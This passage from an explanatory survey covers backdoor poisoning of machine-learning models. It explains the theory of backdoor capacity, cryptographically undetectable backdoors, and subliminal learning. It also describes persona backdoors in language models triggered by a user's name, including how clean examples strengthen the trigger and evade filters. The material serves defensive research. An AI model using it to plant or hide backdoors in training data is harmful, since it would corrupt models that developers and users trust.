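Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a proof, but the core of the argument is that a search's only input is the dataset. Suppose 500 cats in a dataset wear hats, either because their owners dressed them up or because an attacker edited the photographs. If the two histories lead to identical datasets, the search returns the same located set for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Dana's entry raised the same problem, because the tables were identical whichever rows were forged. A record of who supplied each photograph might settle the question,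 since it contains information that the images don't.

Every search based on the data alone therefore needs an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the ones behind existing defences:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's hidden features | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | The trigger is a hat |
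| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean inputs | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Features too common for the attacker to imitate are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

Partition certificates depend on the last assumption, and the datamodel-based detector replaces all four with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. This is a good argument if the goal is a safe model, but it is less helpful for finding which examples the attacker inserted.

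### When a model has room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021) conclude in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that poisoned data can create a backdoor only if the model can learn something extra without changing its answers on clean data.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct label is the sign of the first number. In clean data, the second number is always 0. A linear classifier with weights 1 and 0 is always right on clean data, and so is one with weights 1 and −5, because the −5 always multiplies 0. But setting the second number to 1 makes the classifier with weights 1 and −5 output "negative" whatever the first number is. An attacker can produce such a classifier by adding training examples with a positive first number, a second number of 1 and the label "negative".

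If the second number varied over the whole range in clean data, a weight of −5 would cause many errors on clean inputs, so the model could not contain this backdoor and still be accurate on them.

Manoj and Blum use memorization capacity to measure how much room a set of classifiers leaves for backdoors. The capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that can be given any combination of labels, one per set, by some available classifier that still agrees with the truth on clean data with probability 1. For linear classifiers with d features, the capacity is at least d − s if the clean data varies in only s directions and the trigger can shift an input in any direction. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like.

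They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity, counting only sets of inputs that the allowed triggers can produce, is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. The theorem assumes that:

- there are two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of the data
- some available classifier labels every input correctly
- the trigger doesn't change the correct label of an input
- the attacker knows the true labels and the distribution of the data, and adds only mislabelled examples with the trigger
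- training returns a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training data.

The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the model class and the attacker's desired success rate. It doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which fits Souly and colleagues' results on language models.

In practice, there is probably plenty of capacity for backdoors, because large neural networks can memorise even random labels, and natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If the capacity were zero, poisoned data could not plant a backdoor, so there would be no need to locate it.

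### Detecting poison by training against every trigger

Manoj and Blum also show how a defender could detect poison with a form of adversarial training. The classifier must predict each training example's label both when the example is unchanged and after any allowed trigger is added. If the training set contains clean stop signs, the classifier must output "stop" for stop signs with a yellow square. If the set also contains many stop signs with a yellow square that are labeled "speed limit", no classifier can fit both labels, and the training loss stays high.

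With enough data, the defender therefore either gets a classifier that resists the backdoor or learns that the training set is corrupted. This guarantee holds only if the defender knows the possible triggers, can minimise this stricter loss, and uses a model class that isn't too complex for it. In a test on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, as predicted.

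A high loss shows that the data contains poison, but not which examples are poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out the poison and learning a backdoor-resistant classifier are nearly equivalent problems. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a good enough filter gives a resistant classifier. If at most a sixth is poisoned, a method that can learn a resistant classifier despite twice that share of poison also gives a filter. Intuitively, the second result holds because a resistant classifier disagrees with the labels of most poisoned examples, so its disagreements can be used to find them.

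The filter only has to remove enough poison for adversarial training on the remaining data to work. This is the kind of location guarantee a defender wants, but it depends on knowing the possible triggers in advance, so a defender who lists only small patches gets no guarantee against a trigger such as a hat.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Cryptography gives much stronger results about hiding backdoors, for a different kind of attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a model for a customer. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They prove two kinds of undetectability:

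- For any classifier, the company can make a backdoored version such that someone who can only query the two models can't find a single input on which they differ. This assumes that digital signatures are secure.
- For two specific training methods, even someone with the training data and all the model's parameters can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The methods are random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units, and the proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and graphs are hard.

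"Can't" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help to distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, because the two have almost the same probability distribution. But this backdoor has a different effect, letting the attacker find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs.

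In all these results, the attacker controls the training. For the second kind of undetectability, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The data contains no poisoned examples to find, and retraining on the same data with honestly generated random numbers would remove the backdoor.

A recorded training run helps only if the record covers the random numbers. A replay that reuses the attacker's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together, in which case only one party needs to be honest.

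The theorems therefore don't cover most of the cases above, where an honest developer trains on data that an attacker has poisoned. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues even think that poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because statistical tests can find its traces in a network's hidden features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no poisoning attack it reviews has a formal guarantee of undetectability. This is only weak reassurance, because an attack without such a guarantee may still go unnoticed.

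### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't install a trigger rule that works like a password check through the labels of poisoned data alone. A defender couldn't work out such a rule even after seeing many triggered inputs.

The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. Suppose the attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples labelled as triggered or not, and the model correctly classifies 95% of new triggered inputs and 95% of new ordinary ones. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that detects triggers equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, an attacker can't install that rule through training.

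Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule counted a list as triggered if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight and used the sum. The attacker's models correctly sorted 82–87% of the examples they had trained on, but on new lists both sides' models did no better than guessing.

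The theorem assumes that the defender can see the model's parameters and all its inputs, and that the training procedure is public apart from the trigger rule. It also assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor. The theorem doesn't apply if the attacker optimises the poisoned inputs using a secret key.

The biggest assumption is that the defender has enough labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model, using an existing method that searches for strings likely to activate the backdoor. When the trigger combined up to eight strings, this worked with somewhat more examples than the attacker had needed, but most attempts failed when it combined ten.

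Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule but not removing the backdoor. But a defender who has the rule can apply it to the training data and mark every triggered example that has the attacker's response. So for this type of attack, the main obstacle to finding the poisoned examples is getting enough triggered inputs.

### Examples that look harmless one at a time

Language models can also pick up behaviours that none of their training examples shows. In an experiment that Clarke and colleagues describe, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using only outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in contexts unrelated to birds.

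This kind of generalisation can produce a backdoor. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues used only 90 examples to train a model to adopt a persona. After training on these alone, the model showed the persona with or without the trigger. When the training data also included 3,000 harmless examples written by the model itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues also turned the bird names into a backdoor. They put the name Michael in front of 600 requests that were answered with outdated bird names. Trained on these alone, the language model Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. They then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. This raised the rate for Michael to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low. A reviewer who saw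 Michael ask for a bird and get the answer "Swallow-tailed Hawk" would have no reason to remove the example.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model picks up a behaviour from training examples that have no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then completes lists of numbers. The researchers filter out any visible reference to cats and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. The student often shows the same fondness for cats. This is a general trait rather than a backdoor, but the same method can also produce backdoors, as in the model that answered Michael in German.

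Later work suggests that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. This may be too strong, because Clarke and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. With LoRA and plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimizer, AdamW, the model never answered Michael in German.

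Reading the examples can still work for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a language model told how the attack worked could pick out every poisoned example in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. But a related attack that Draganov's team designed survived every data filter they tried, including filters informed of how it worked.

### Which examples are responsible

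In these cases, it isn't obvious what a search for the responsible examples should return. Clarke and colleagues turn their explanation for the German answers, that the clean lists show the model that the name matters, into a simple regression model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With q = 1 and the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

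| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0% |

The formula reproduces the general pattern of the experiments, but it can't explain why a very large number of poisoned lists sometimes works without any clean ones.

The poisoned and clean lists behave like two rows that a database query joins. A witness for the backdoor must contain enough of both, so a replay test would trace the backdoor to both groups equally. Leave-one-out effects are close to zero for both groups because removing a single list changes almost nothing.

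A defender can still define the poisoned examples as the ones an attacker inserted or altered, and deleting exactly those removes the backdoor. But this definition depends on where the examples came from, which the defender cannot determine from their content or their effect on the model. The definition also does not apply when there is no attacker, yet a developer who collected old bird names for a good reason could get the same strange behaviour.

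This makes records of the source more useful. A developer who knows which model wrote each list of numbers, and what instructions it had, can easily find the poisoned lists even if they look harmless. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining provenance with checks of the whole dataset and the trained model.

However, the developer should keep these records outside the training text, because a label meant to help trace the data could itself become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that removing the names from all the examples removed the backdoor. They suggest deleting or standardising any tags or templates that identify a source before mixing data from different sources.

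### Removal without location

If the poison is too hard to locate, a defender may still be able to remove its effect. Partition certificates do this when the attacker has poisoned few enough examples. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) presents a different method that works even for undetectable backdoors. The method uses the suspect model only in ways an attacker can't exploit, and produces essentially the same answers whether or not the model has a backdoor.

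Their method for linear functions is the easiest to follow. Suppose the correct output is roughly a linear function of the input, and the model is accurate on most inputs but has a backdoor at the input x. The defender can estimate the correct output at x without running the model on x. They choose two random points on a straight line through x, run the model on those, and extend the line through its outputs back to x. If the outputs at distances 1 and 2 from x in the same direction are 5 and 7, the output at x should be 3, whatever the backdoor would have produced. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against the few points where the model is wrong.

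The random points must be spread evenly over all possible inputs, so that the attacker can't steer the defender into choosing bad ones. The calculation also magnifies errors. If the two answers were 5.1 and 6.9, each off by 0.1, the estimate would be 3.3, which is off by 0.3. With n input features, the basic guarantee requires the model's error on most inputs to be at most about 1/(20n) of the error allowed in the final answer.

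They prove results for three kinds of function:

| Correct labels are close to | Inputs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Uniform over a bounded convex region | A safe answer for one input at a time |
| A polynomial of degree d | Uniform over a bounded convex region | The same, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |
| A Fourier-heavy function | Uniform over all strings of n bits | A complete clean model |

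We can write any function of bits, with each bit equal to 1 or −1, as a weighted sum of products of the bits. It is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or reasonably large. For example, the function that equals −1 only when both of its inputs are −1 is

0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

A backdoor that flips the answer on 0.1% of inputs can shift each weight by at most 0.002, which is too little to hide any of these four terms or make another term look large. The defender therefore uses the suspect model only to identify the large terms, and estimates their weights from trusted examples. The resulting model doesn't depend on which backdoor the attacker chose, or on whether there was one. For this function, the theorem covers suspect models that are wrong on up to about 0.17% of inputs.

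All three results make assumptions about the correct labels and the distribution of inputs, but none about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a few trusted examples, and the basic method for linear functions needs no other labelled examples. Trusted examples may be harder to get after a poisoning attack, because the defender can't simply take them from the poisoned training set.

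Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every data distribution and still use substantially fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. For instance, when the correct labels have no structure, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about the correct answer at x.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real models. Photographs of road signs are far from evenly spread over all possible pixel values, and their labels aren't known to be close to any of these three kinds of function.
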